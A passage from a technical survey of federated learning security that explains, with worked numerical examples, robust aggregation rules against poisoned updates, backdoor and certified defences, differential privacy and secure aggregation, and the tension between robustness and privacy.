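The attack weakens as the number of participants grows. With synchronised gradients and 12 participants, it still ranked a batch with the property above one without it about 80% of the time, but it did worse with more participants. Under FedAvg with up to five participants, the attacker detected two faces when they made up 80% of one participant's photographs, but failed to detect two others. The attacker could still identify text by certain authors with 30 participants, probably because those authors used unusual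 combinations of words.

### Vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, a client sees the parameters for its own features and the partial results of joint predictions, so the attacks take a different form. Suppose a bank and a retailer jointly compute a credit score as a weighted sum. If the bank knows that the total is 2.0, that its own features contribute 1.2, and that the retailer's only feature has a weight of 0.4, it can calculate that the feature's value is 2. With several unknown features, one prediction isn't enough to determine them all. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe passive attacks that recover another party's features from logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and neural networks when the attacker knows the features' names, types and ranges. The coordinator, which receives gradients, can also use a version of the gradient search on batches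 of up to 160 records. Membership inference is also possible, at least when two parties train a binary classifier.

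## How do defences limit the effect of poisoned updates?

Most defences against poisoning change how the server combines the updates, so that a few false ones cannot move the result far. An example with a single parameter lets us compare the basic rules. In one round, four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.2, which average 1.0375, and a fifth, dishonest client sends −10. The plain average of all five is −1.17, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

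Changing the weights wouldn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if updates are combined using fixed, nonzero weights, one attacker who knows the other updates can produce any result it wants. For instance, it can make this average exactly −2 by sending −14.15. A robust rule therefore has to make an update's influence depend on how it compares with the others.

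### The basic rules on five clients

In order, the five values are −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the $m$ lowest and the $m$ highest values and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} g_{(i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $m$ is the number of malicious clients the server allows for, and $g_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. With $m = 1$, the server drops −10 and 1.2 and averages the other three values to get 0.98.

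Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N_i$, and the server uses the update with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

With five clients and one attacker, each score covers two neighbours:

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.05 | 0.0100 + 0.0225 = 0.0325 |
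| 1.0 | 1.05 and 0.9 | 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0125 |
| 1.05 | 1.0 and 0.9 (1.2 is equally close) | 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.0250 |
| 1.2 | 1.05 and 1.0 | 0.0225 + 0.0400 = 0.0625 |
| −10 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 118.81 + 121 = 239.81 |

Krum picks 1.0. Blanchard and colleagues left distant updates out of the score because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. Suppose a second attacker joins the one sending −10 and sends −1.17. This value is the average of all six updates, so it has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to them, and a server that counted every distance would select it.

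Multi-Krum averages the updates with the lowest scores. If the server keeps four of the five, the result is 1.0375, which equals the average of the honest updates.

Now suppose the attacker sends 0.92, just inside the honest range:

| Rule | Attacker sends −10 | Attacker sends 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.17 | 1.014 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.92 |
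| Multi-Krum, keeping four | 1.0375 | 0.9675 |

The trimmed mean drops two honest values, 0.9 and 1.2, and includes the false one. Krum selects the false value because it lies close to 0.9 and 1.0. Multi-Krum includes the false value and leaves out the honest 1.2. The median is still an honest client's value, but the attacker has pulled it slightly below the honest clients' median of 1.025. The plain average comes closest to the honest average of 1.0375.

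A single shift this small does little harm, but an attacker can repeat it for every parameter in every round. In one test from *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), a single attacker among ten clients used alternating minimisation to imitate honest updates, and Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

### Assumptions, limits and costs

Zhang and colleagues list how many malicious clients each rule tolerates and how its computing cost grows with the number of parameters, $d$. For 50 clients, their limits work out as follows:

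| Rule | Condition | Most attackers among 50 | Does the server need a bound on $m$? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $2m+1<n$ | 24 | No | $O(dn)$ |
| Trimmed mean | $2m+1<n$ | 24 | Yes | $O(dn \log n)$ |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | $2m+2<n$ | 23 | Yes | $O(dn^2)$ |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4m+3$ | 11 | Yes | $O(dn^2)$ |
| Geometric median | $2m+1<n$ | 24 | No | $O(Tdn)$ for $T$ iterations |

Within these limits, the attackers cannot move the result as far as they like, but they may still move it far enough to stop the model from learning. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of $n$: 1,225 pairs for 50 clients and 499,500 for 1,000. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts one more neighbour in each score and tolerates any minority of attackers, or up to 24 of 50 clients instead of 23.

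All five rules assume IID data. For the median and the trimmed mean, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how far the trained parameters may lie from the best ones. Let $s$ be the number of examples per client and $\rho = m/n$ the malicious share. For strongly convex losses, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the errors are

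$$\text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}, \qquad \text{median: } \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}} + \frac{1}{s}$$

With 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and 100 examples per client, the three terms are 0.02, 0.014 and 0.01. Yin and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the first two. More data per client shrinks all three terms, but more clients shrink only the second if the malicious share stays the same. The third term, which the median adds, matters mainly when clients hold little data.

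The trimmed mean also has disadvantages. Its proof relies on a stricter assumption than the median's about how rare very large gradients are, and the server has to guess $m$. If the guess is too low, false values remain, and if it is too high, the server discards honest ones. In Yin and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, 5% of the 40 clients flipped their labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under the plain average, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean.

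These error rates also depend on how regular the gradients are. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only a limit on how much the gradients vary in any direction. Under this assumption, the worst-case error of both rules is $\sqrt{d}$ times the best possible, where $d$ is the number of model parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

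Krum's original proof requires honest gradients to be very precise. Their typical distance from the true gradient must be smaller than the true gradient's length divided by a factor that depends on $n$ and $m$. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, this factor is about 20 for 50 clients and ten attackers. But "A Little Is Enough" works best when honest gradients vary by more than their average size, so the proof doesn't cover the conditions where that attack is most effective. Clients can reduce this variation by using larger batches, but halving it takes batches four times as large.

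### How robust is Multi-Krum?

Practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it uses more of the honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slower version, which reruns Krum after each selection, but not for the usual version, which computes the scores once. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove one for the usual version, using a score that counts one more neighbour than the original.

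They measure robustness by comparing the rule's error with the honest clients' own spread. If $F$ is the rule's result, $\bar g$ is the honest average and $H$ is the set of honest clients, the robustness coefficient is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\lVert F - \bar g \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert g_i - \bar g \rVert^2}$$

When the attacker in the five-client example sends 0.92, Krum's squared error is 0.0138 and the honest variance is 0.0117, a ratio of 1.18. For 50 clients and ten attackers, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas put Krum's coefficient, the worst case of this ratio, between 1.5 and 7.8. An earlier upper bound in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) is 8. For Multi-Krum with 40 updates kept, the range is 1.3 to 4.4. Multi-Krum has the better guarantee, but the ranges overlap, so these bounds alone don't prove that it is more robust than Krum at this size. No rule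 can have a coefficient below $m/(n-2m)$, which is one third here.

### Bulyan and the geometric median

A server that compares updates only by distance can miss one very large false value in an otherwise ordinary update. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) addresses this weakness. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the honest values of each have a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. If an attacker takes the honest average and adds 10 to one parameter, the false update is also about 14 from each honest one, even though the added 10 is a thousand standard deviations.

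Bulyan adds a check on each parameter. In the version *FedGraM* (2025) describes, the server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n-2m$ updates. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4m$ values closest to it. The value with 10 added is far from the median, so the server leaves it out of the average. With 50 clients and ten attackers, the server selects 30 updates and averages ten values per parameter. Bulyan needs at least seven clients to handle one attacker, so the five-client example doesn't include it.

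The extra step does not stop an attacker whose updates stay near the centre. Baruch and colleagues argued that their attack gets past both parts of Bulyan because Krum tends to select the false updates and their values lie close to the median.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole but doesn't have to select any of them. It is the point $z$ with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates:

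$$\min_z \sum_{k} \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ usually reflect the size of each client's dataset. The distances are not squared, so one update far from the others shifts the result less than it would shift the average. For a single parameter with equal weights, the result is the ordinary median, which is 1.0 in the example.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) approximates this point with a series of weighted averages. In each step, an update's weight is $\alpha_k$ divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a small minimum distance to avoid division by zero. Starting from the plain average of −1.17, three steps give 0.38, 0.85 and 0.94. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps were enough in practice. Three steps require about three times as much communication as a plain average.

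This method works with secure aggregation because the server needs only sums. However, each client computes its own weight, so a dishonest client could report a false one. Pillutla and colleagues therefore assume that a client may send a false model but behaves correctly while the server combines the models. If malicious clients hold 20% of the total weight, their guarantee is that the combined model will be at most 2.7 times as far from the best model as the worst honest client's model is.

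### Looking for a common direction

When attackers coordinate, their false updates can stand out as a group even if each value looks ordinary. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who designed Min-Max and Min-Sum, also proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer. To save time, the server uses only a random sample of the parameters. It subtracts the average update from each update, then finds the direction in which the updates vary most, known as the top singular vector. The server removes the updates that lie furthest along this direction.

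If ten of 50 clients shift each of 10,000 parameters by one standard deviation, no single value looks unusual. But the shifts share a common direction, and if the honest values vary independently, the attack adds 1,600 times the variance of one parameter along that direction (0.2 × 0.8 × 10,000). The method assumes balanced IID data, since a group of honest clients with similar unusual data would also create a common direction. Its computation time grows with the cube of the number of sampled parameters.

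SignGuard uses a simpler measure of direction, the signs of an update's entries. The server removes updates that are much longer or shorter than the median length, then counts the positive, negative and zero entries in a sample of each remaining update. It groups clients with similar counts and averages the updates from the largest group. This can expose an attack that reverses many signs, but an attacker who keeps the usual proportions of signs can pass the test.

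### Using earlier rounds

Centred clipping starts from the previous round's result, $v$, and limits how far each update may pull the new result away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

Let $v$ be 1.1 and the limit $\tau$ be 0.5. The attacker's −10 lies 11.1 below $v$, but the server counts it as only 0.5 below, so the result is 0.95. No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n = 0.1$. If the attacker sends 0.92 instead, no update exceeds the limit and the result is the plain average, 1.014.

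To counter small shifts over many rounds, clients send their momentum, a running average of their gradients, instead of the latest gradient. If each round's momentum is 90% the old momentum and 10% the new gradient, and the noise is independent from round to round, the noise in the momentum has a standard deviation only about 23% of that in a single gradient. An attacker who hides within the spread of honest updates must then stay much closer to their mean. Centred clipping takes at most $O(dn)$ time. Momentum doesn't reduce the noise from a phone that takes part only once, because the phone has no earlier gradients to average.

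FLDetector checks whether each client's behaviour is consistent over time. Khan and colleagues describe how the server predicts client $k$'s next update from its last one and the change in the global model:

$$\hat g_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + \hat H_t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The matrix $\hat H_t$ estimates how gradients change as the parameters change. In a model with one parameter, suppose the last gradient was 1.0, the parameter has since fallen by 0.1, and $\hat H_t$ is 2. The predicted gradient is 1.0 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. An honest client that sends 0.82 differs from it by 0.02, while an attacker that sends −1 differs by 1.8. The server averages each client's errors over several rounds and splits the clients into groups. If it finds a suspicious group, it removes those clients and restarts the training.

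To repair a poisoned model with FedRecover, the server repeats the training without the malicious clients. It mostly estimates the honest clients' new updates from the stored ones instead of asking for them:

$$\hat g_t^k = g_t^k + \hat H_t^k(\hat w_t - w_t)$$

The first term on the right is the stored update, and the second corrects for the difference between the recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the original one. The server requests exact updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals afterwards, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and in the last rounds. Khan and colleagues used 20 initial rounds of exact updates and then one every tenth round. With these settings, 2,000 rounds of recovery need about 218 rounds of exact updates before the final ones.

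FedRecover reduces the clients' work but needs a lot of storage. For 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, the stored updates take up 800 gigabytes. Both methods also need regular updates from the same clients, so Khan and colleagues judge them incompatible with cross-device systems.

### Using data at the server

In FLTrust, the server's own update, $g_0$, comes from clean data that attackers don't control. Each client's trust score is $S_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$. The server also rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ before taking the weighted average:

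$$\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and an attacker sends (6, 8). Their scores are 0.8 and 0.6. Rescaling shortens the attacker's update to (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average is about (0.71, 0.69). The attacker gains nothing from sending a longer update, but it still gets 43% of the weight because its update points partly in the same direction as the server's. If it had sent (−6, 8), its score would have been zero.

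FLTrust relies on the server's dataset being clean and similar enough to the clients' data. It doesn't need an honest majority, so it has no fixed limit on the number of attackers. Other defences use such a dataset to test the updates directly. In loss-based rejection, the server compares the loss with and without each update and drops the updates that increase it. Sageflow sets each model's weight based on its loss, and in SmartFL the server optimises one weight per client. FedGraM, which is designed to counter untargeted attacks, examines the Gram matrix of each model's embeddings. This matrix contains the inner products between the vectors that the model computes for different inputs.

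In Cronus, clients send the server their predictions on a set of examples instead of their model parameters. With 1,000 examples and ten classes, each client sends 10,000 numbers instead of millions, which gives attackers fewer values in which to hide a change.

### Defences against backdoors

Norm clipping targets the long updates that attackers use for model replacement. The server shortens any update $\Delta$ that exceeds a limit $M$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

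$$\frac{\Delta}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta \rVert / M)}$$

If ten clients take part and $M = 1$, an update of length 10 can move the plain average by 1. Clipping reduces that to 0.1. The attacker can still add a little of the backdoor in every round, as it does with projected gradient descent. A limit low enough to prevent this would also slow honest training.

The server can also add a little random noise to the average of the clipped updates. Combining clipping with this noise is called weak differential privacy because it gives no formal guarantee. The noise disturbs the small parameter changes that a backdoor may rely on, while honest clients keep retraining the model on the main task. More noise weakens the backdoor further but can lower main-task accuracy.

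The robust learning rate lets clients vote on the direction of each parameter. The server adds up the signs of their changes, counting +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. If the total is at least a threshold $\theta$ in either direction, it takes the normal step, and otherwise it reverses the step:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

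With ten clients and $\theta = 4$, a vote of seven to three passes, while a vote of six to four reverses the step. Attackers are usually a minority, so a parameter that mainly serves the backdoor should fail the vote. Honest clients may also disagree, especially late in training or when their data differ, and the server then undoes useful learning.

FoolsGold targets a group of fake clients trying to plant the same backdoor. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the directions of these totals, looking mainly at the output layer. It gives little weight to clients whose totals point in similar directions. If two attackers have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and an honest client's greatest similarity to any other client is 0.3, each attacker gets an initial weight of 0.02 and the honest client gets 0.7. The comparison takes $O(sn^2)$ time, where $s$ is now the number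 of output-layer parameters.

The method fails against a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble any other client's. It can also penalise honest clients with IID data, because their updates resemble one another. Auror, by contrast, keeps the larger group of clients, so it only works if honest clients are similar and in the majority.

FLAME combines several of these methods. The server first groups updates by direction and removes the outliers, then shortens any remaining update that exceeds the median length to that length. If the lengths are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 20, the limit is 1.1. The operator therefore doesn't have to choose a fixed limit that may become unsuitable as training progresses. Finally, the server adds noise in proportion to the median length, with the aim of adding only enough to remove a backdoor. FLAME takes $O(dn^2)$ time because it compares every pair of updates.

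Pruning takes place after training. Honest clients or the server run clean examples through the model to find neurons that seldom activate. A backdoor may use these neurons because the main task doesn't need them, so the server removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. Further training on clean data can then restore the lost accuracy. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that the main task also uses, so that pruning them would ruin the model.

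### Certified defences

Some of the rules above come with guarantees about the combined update, and others have none. A certified defence instead guarantees that the model's prediction for a given input would stay the same under any attack within a stated limit.

CRFL was the first method to certify predictions against backdoors in federated learning, according to Zhang and colleagues. In each round, the server clips the global model's parameters and adds noise. At prediction time, CRFL takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the finished model. If the winning label leads by enough, CRFL certifies that no backdoor within a calculated bound could have changed it.

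Ensemble methods assume a limit on the number of malicious clients instead. Khan and colleagues describe one that trains a separate model on every possible group of $k$ clients and takes a vote. A malicious client can affect only the groups that contain it. With 50 clients in groups of five, one attacker belongs to 10% of the groups. In the worst case, it moves 10% of all votes from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 20 percentage points, so any label with a larger lead is certified as safe. For example, if "cat" gets 70% of the votes and "dog" gets 20%, one attacker cannot change the result.

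With ten attackers, 69% of the groups would include at least one, so no lead would be large enough. Smaller groups are less likely to include an attacker but produce less accurate models. There are also 2.1 million ways to choose five clients from 50, so an operator would have to train models on only a sample of the groups and allow for the uncertainty. Both kinds of certificate guarantee only that attackers within the limit did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

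### Telling unusual clients from malicious ones

Suppose the fifth client in the first example is an honest hospital that treats a rare disease and sends 3.0. The average of the five updates is then 1.43, but the median is 1.05, the trimmed mean is 1.08, and Krum still selects 1.0. The last three rules largely ignore the hospital's update, and if this happens in every round, the model may never learn to recognise the disease. An attacker could equally have sent 3.0, and the server cannot distinguish the two cases from this round's updates alone.

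Non-IID data can make the median fail even without attackers. If three clients, each with a different label, send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the median of every parameter is zero, so the model doesn't change. The geometric median avoids this problem here because it equals the average. But Bareilles and colleagues' lower bound means that any rule's worst-case error grows with the differences between honest clients' updates. Clients can reduce these differences by using more examples per update, but if their data is non-IID, some difference remains however many examples they use.

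Bucketing reduces the differences between updates before the server applies a robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of size $S$, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. If a bucket contains one of each of the three updates above, its average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Random buckets are rarely this balanced, but the average of $S$ independent updates has about $1/S$ of the variance of a single update. The server reshuffles in every round, so an unusual client doesn't always share a bucket with the same clients.

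However, one false update contaminates a whole bucket. With 50 clients, ten attackers and buckets of two, up to ten of the 25 averages could be false, which is still a minority. With buckets of three, false averages could form a majority of the 17. Zhang and colleagues give the limit for bucketing with Krum as $2m+2 < n/S$, where $m$ is the number of attackers, $n$ the number of clients and $S$ the bucket size. Ten attackers among 50 clients satisfy this limit for buckets of two but not three.

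Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-m$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the original example with −10, all four honest values become 1.0375 and the false one becomes −1.76, so the median equals the average of the honest values. If the fifth client is instead the hospital that sends 3.0, the median is still 1.0375, so mixing does not recover the hospital's contribution.

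More information about each client helps in some cases. DeepSight uses the parameters and outputs of a client's model to estimate what kind of data the client trained on, so that the server doesn't reject a model just because it differs from the rest. With FLTrust, the hospital gets a fair weight only if the server's dataset includes the hospital's rare disease or something similar.

Ditto addresses the problem on the client's side. Each client keeps a personal model $v_k$ alongside the global model $w$ and trains it to fit its own data without moving too far from the global one:

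$$\min_{v_k}\ F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w \rVert^2$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, the hospital ignores the global model, which protects its personal model from poisoning but prevents it from benefiting from what the other clients have learned. A large $\lambda$ brings the personal model close to the global model, so it also takes on any damage. The hospital can therefore keep a model that recognises the rare disease even if the server discards its updates, but the other clients still don't learn from its cases.

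## How is clients' data protected, and does that weaken defences against poisoning?

The server needs more information about each client to tell an unusual hospital from a malicious one, but that information also helps a privacy attacker. Clients can protect their data by adding random noise to it, or by hiding their individual updates so that the server can recover only their total. Either method can make false updates harder to recognise.

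### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

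Suppose an attacker's membership test flags 5% of the models trained without a certain patient's X-ray. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, it can flag at most 5% × 2.72 = 13.6% of the models trained with it, whatever else the attacker knows. The same inequality limits how often a membership attack can be right when half the candidates are members:

| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible accuracy |
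|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The passive server in Nasr and colleagues' attack was right 79% of the time, which would not have been possible if the model had been trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the guarantee allows an attack to be right almost every time, though real attacks may be much less accurate than that.

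The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures. A method that published one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, so $\delta$ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues list three useful properties of differential privacy. Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output further, so the operator can publish the model. The $\varepsilon$ values of successive computations add up. A method that protects one record with $\varepsilon$ protects a group of $K$ records with $K\varepsilon$.

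Simple addition overstates the loss over many rounds. A variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy measures the loss by a number $\rho$, which also adds up, and converts the total at the end:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a round with $\rho = 0.01$ has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.69. A hundred such rounds have a total $\rho$ of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.8, whereas adding the $\varepsilon$ values would give 69.

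The definition can also protect a whole client, if $D$ and $D'$ differ by all of one client's records. Suppose a phone holds 200 messages and the system protects each with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The guarantee for all the messages together is only $\varepsilon = 20$, which is too weak to be useful, so phones need client-level protection. In a consortium of five hospitals, client-level protection would have to hide a fifth of the data. Protecting each patient is more realistic, provided that all of a patient's records count as a single unit.

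### Who adds the noise

In the central version, the server shortens each update to a maximum length $C$, adds up the updates, and adds normally distributed noise to every parameter of the sum. One client can change the sum by at most $C$, so a round with loss $\rho$ needs noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{C}{\sqrt{2\rho}}$$

For $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, this is about 7.1. With 100 clients, the noise in the average is 0.071 per parameter. Over a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 71, while the average update has a length of at most 1. With 10,000 clients, the length of the noise falls to 0.71. Client-level privacy therefore distorts the average much less in a large phone system than in a small consortium.

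In the local version, clients that don't trust the server can add the noise themselves. If 10,000 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 7.1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.071 per parameter, 100 times as much as in the central version. In general, local noise is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times as large for $n$ clients.

A third arrangement, distributed differential privacy, largely avoids this drawback. Each of the 10,000 clients adds noise of only 0.071, which combines to the required 7.1 in the sum. That noise barely protects a single update, so the clients must also hide their individual updates from the server.

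### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum. The arithmetic wraps around, for example from 99 back to 0, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

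Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 3, 5 and 7. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 25, and B and C on 90:

| Client | Calculation | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 40 + 25 | 68 |
| B | 5 − 40 + 90 | 55 |
| C | 7 − 25 − 90 = −108 | 92 |

The server adds 68, 55 and 92 to get 215, which wraps around to 15, the correct sum.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore split their secrets into shares and distribute them beforehand, so that the server can reconstruct C's masks with help from enough of the remaining clients. But if C's message is merely late, the server could then remove the masks from it and read the 7. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask. For any one client, the others reveal shares of either the pairwise masks or the private one, but never both.

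In practice, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it into a mask as long as the update. For 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values, Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits for each masked value, because the sum of 1,024 16-bit values can need that many. The server's work can be a bigger obstacle. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), reconstructing the masks takes up most of the running time, and this work grows with the square of the number of clients.

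The server still sees the sum of the clients' updates. If a parameter changes only when someone types a certain word, the server learns that at least one client typed it, though not which. Comparing rounds can reveal more. If clients A, B and C produce a sum of 15 and the next round, without C, produces 8, C's update was probably about 7. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) discusses this risk, which the server can reduce by choosing the groups of clients carefully. The paper also proposes a check against a server that sends different models to different clients. Each client reports a short fingerprint of the model it received, and a committee of clients excludes those whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

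Noise can limit what the sum reveals, so secure aggregation and differential privacy complement each other.

### Encryption, compression and other perturbation

Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on encrypted numbers. An additive scheme supports only sums, while a fully homomorphic one also supports multiplication. Someone must hold the decryption key, so clients have to trust a key holder or split the key among several parties. *Flamingo* (2023) describes splitting the key as very inefficient for long updates and uses masks instead. As with secure aggregation, whoever receives the decrypted total can still study it.

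Gradient compression needs much less computation. The client sets small entries of its gradient to zero and sends only the large ones, which gives an attacker fewer entries to match. But the large entries may be the most revealing, such as those for words the client has just typed, and removing too many entries harms training. Compression can also interfere with robust rules. If each client sends only its largest 10% of entries and these differ between clients, the median across clients is zero for most parameters.

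Other methods distort the training data, perturb only the fully connected layers, or add a disturbance that the server can remove. The last protects against eavesdroppers but not against the server. None of these provides a guarantee like differential privacy's, so each needs testing against an attacker who knows about it.

### Why robust rules conflict with privacy

Secure aggregation makes it impossible to run most robust rules in their usual form. The median of the masked values 68, 55 and 92 does not reveal the median of the original values 3, 5 and 7. The server also cannot look for outliers, because every masked value is equally random. If the five clients of the earlier example send their values through secure aggregation, the server learns only that they add up to −5.85, and cannot find the client that sent −10. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption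 for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), it is still unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum are compatible with existing secure aggregation. The geometric median is an exception, because Pillutla and colleagues' method needs only a series of sums.

With local noise, the server still sees every update, but the honest ones vary more. In the five-client example, the honest values have a variance of 0.0117. If each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance rises to about 0.20 on average, 17 times as much. The error that a robust rule permits grows in proportion, and malicious updates become harder to tell from honest ones.

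In *Giskard*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) compared local noise with noise added after aggregation, using handwritten characters and 11,850 clients, 24% of them malicious. Under sign flipping, accuracy stayed near 91% when noise was added after aggregation. Local noise lowered it by about 56 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 3 points at $\varepsilon = 100$. Inner-product manipulation did more damage. Even at $\varepsilon = 100$, which gives practically no privacy guarantee, the median reached only 10% accuracy with local noise, against 63.1% with noise added after aggregation.

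Adding the noise after a robust rule can also have a drawback, because the rule may need more noise than a plain average. Replacing one client can move a plain average by at most $2C/n$. For Krum, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that the change can be as large as $2C$, because Krum may switch from one client's update to another's. With 50 clients, Krum therefore needs 50 times as much noise in its result as a plain average for the same privacy guarantee.

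### Checking the length of a hidden update

A server can enforce a maximum length without reading the updates. Each client sends its masked update with a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. The commitment prevents the client from changing the hidden numbers later, and the proof shows that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. The server discards any update without a valid proof. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), the server can adjust the limit during training by having clients report the lengths of their updates and using 1.5 times the median. A minority of false reports can shift this median only a little, so the reports need no proof.

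The proof also has to cover the masks. In the example above, C could keep its update within every limit and still disrupt the sum by using a wrong mask. The original protocol protected clients' privacy but did not guarantee a correct result if clients cheated.

Ma and colleagues reduced communication to three rounds per aggregation, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust, the earlier system they chose as a baseline. In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 for ACORN-robust. Most of that difference was waiting time. A client computed for about 1.1 seconds when its update had roughly 1,000 values and 15 seconds when it had 16,000, and nearly all of that time was spent on proofs. The larger update required a 660-kilobyte upload, about 20 times its unprotected size.

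These models are very small. If computing time keeps growing in proportion to the number of values, a model with a million parameters would take about 16 minutes per client in every round on the laptop processor that Ma and colleagues used. They therefore exclude large models from the system's scope.

Checking length also misses many false updates, since their length is ordinary. *ByzSFL* (2025) goes further by having clients calculate the weights for the average themselves and prove they did so correctly.

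### Running robust rules on hidden updates

Full encryption is the most direct way to run a rule such as Krum without exposing the updates. In *Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the server computes encrypted distances between the updates. A separate key centre decrypts and ranks the distances, then sends back an encrypted selection. For ten clients and a ResNet-34, Krum took 30 seconds per epoch without encryption, 11,560 seconds with a standard encryption library, and 548 seconds with Lancelot's improvements. Multi-Krum with 50 clients still took nearly four hours. Clients must also trust the key centre not to help the server decrypt their updates.

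Several servers can share the work instead. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, multiply all the encrypted updates by the same secret random number $r$. The servers compute squared distances and jointly decrypt them. Every distance is then $r^2$ times too large, but their order is unchanged, so Krum selects the same update. The cost depends heavily on the rule. For a small model with 100,000 parameters and two servers, they report the following traffic in gigabytes:

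| Clients | Length check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
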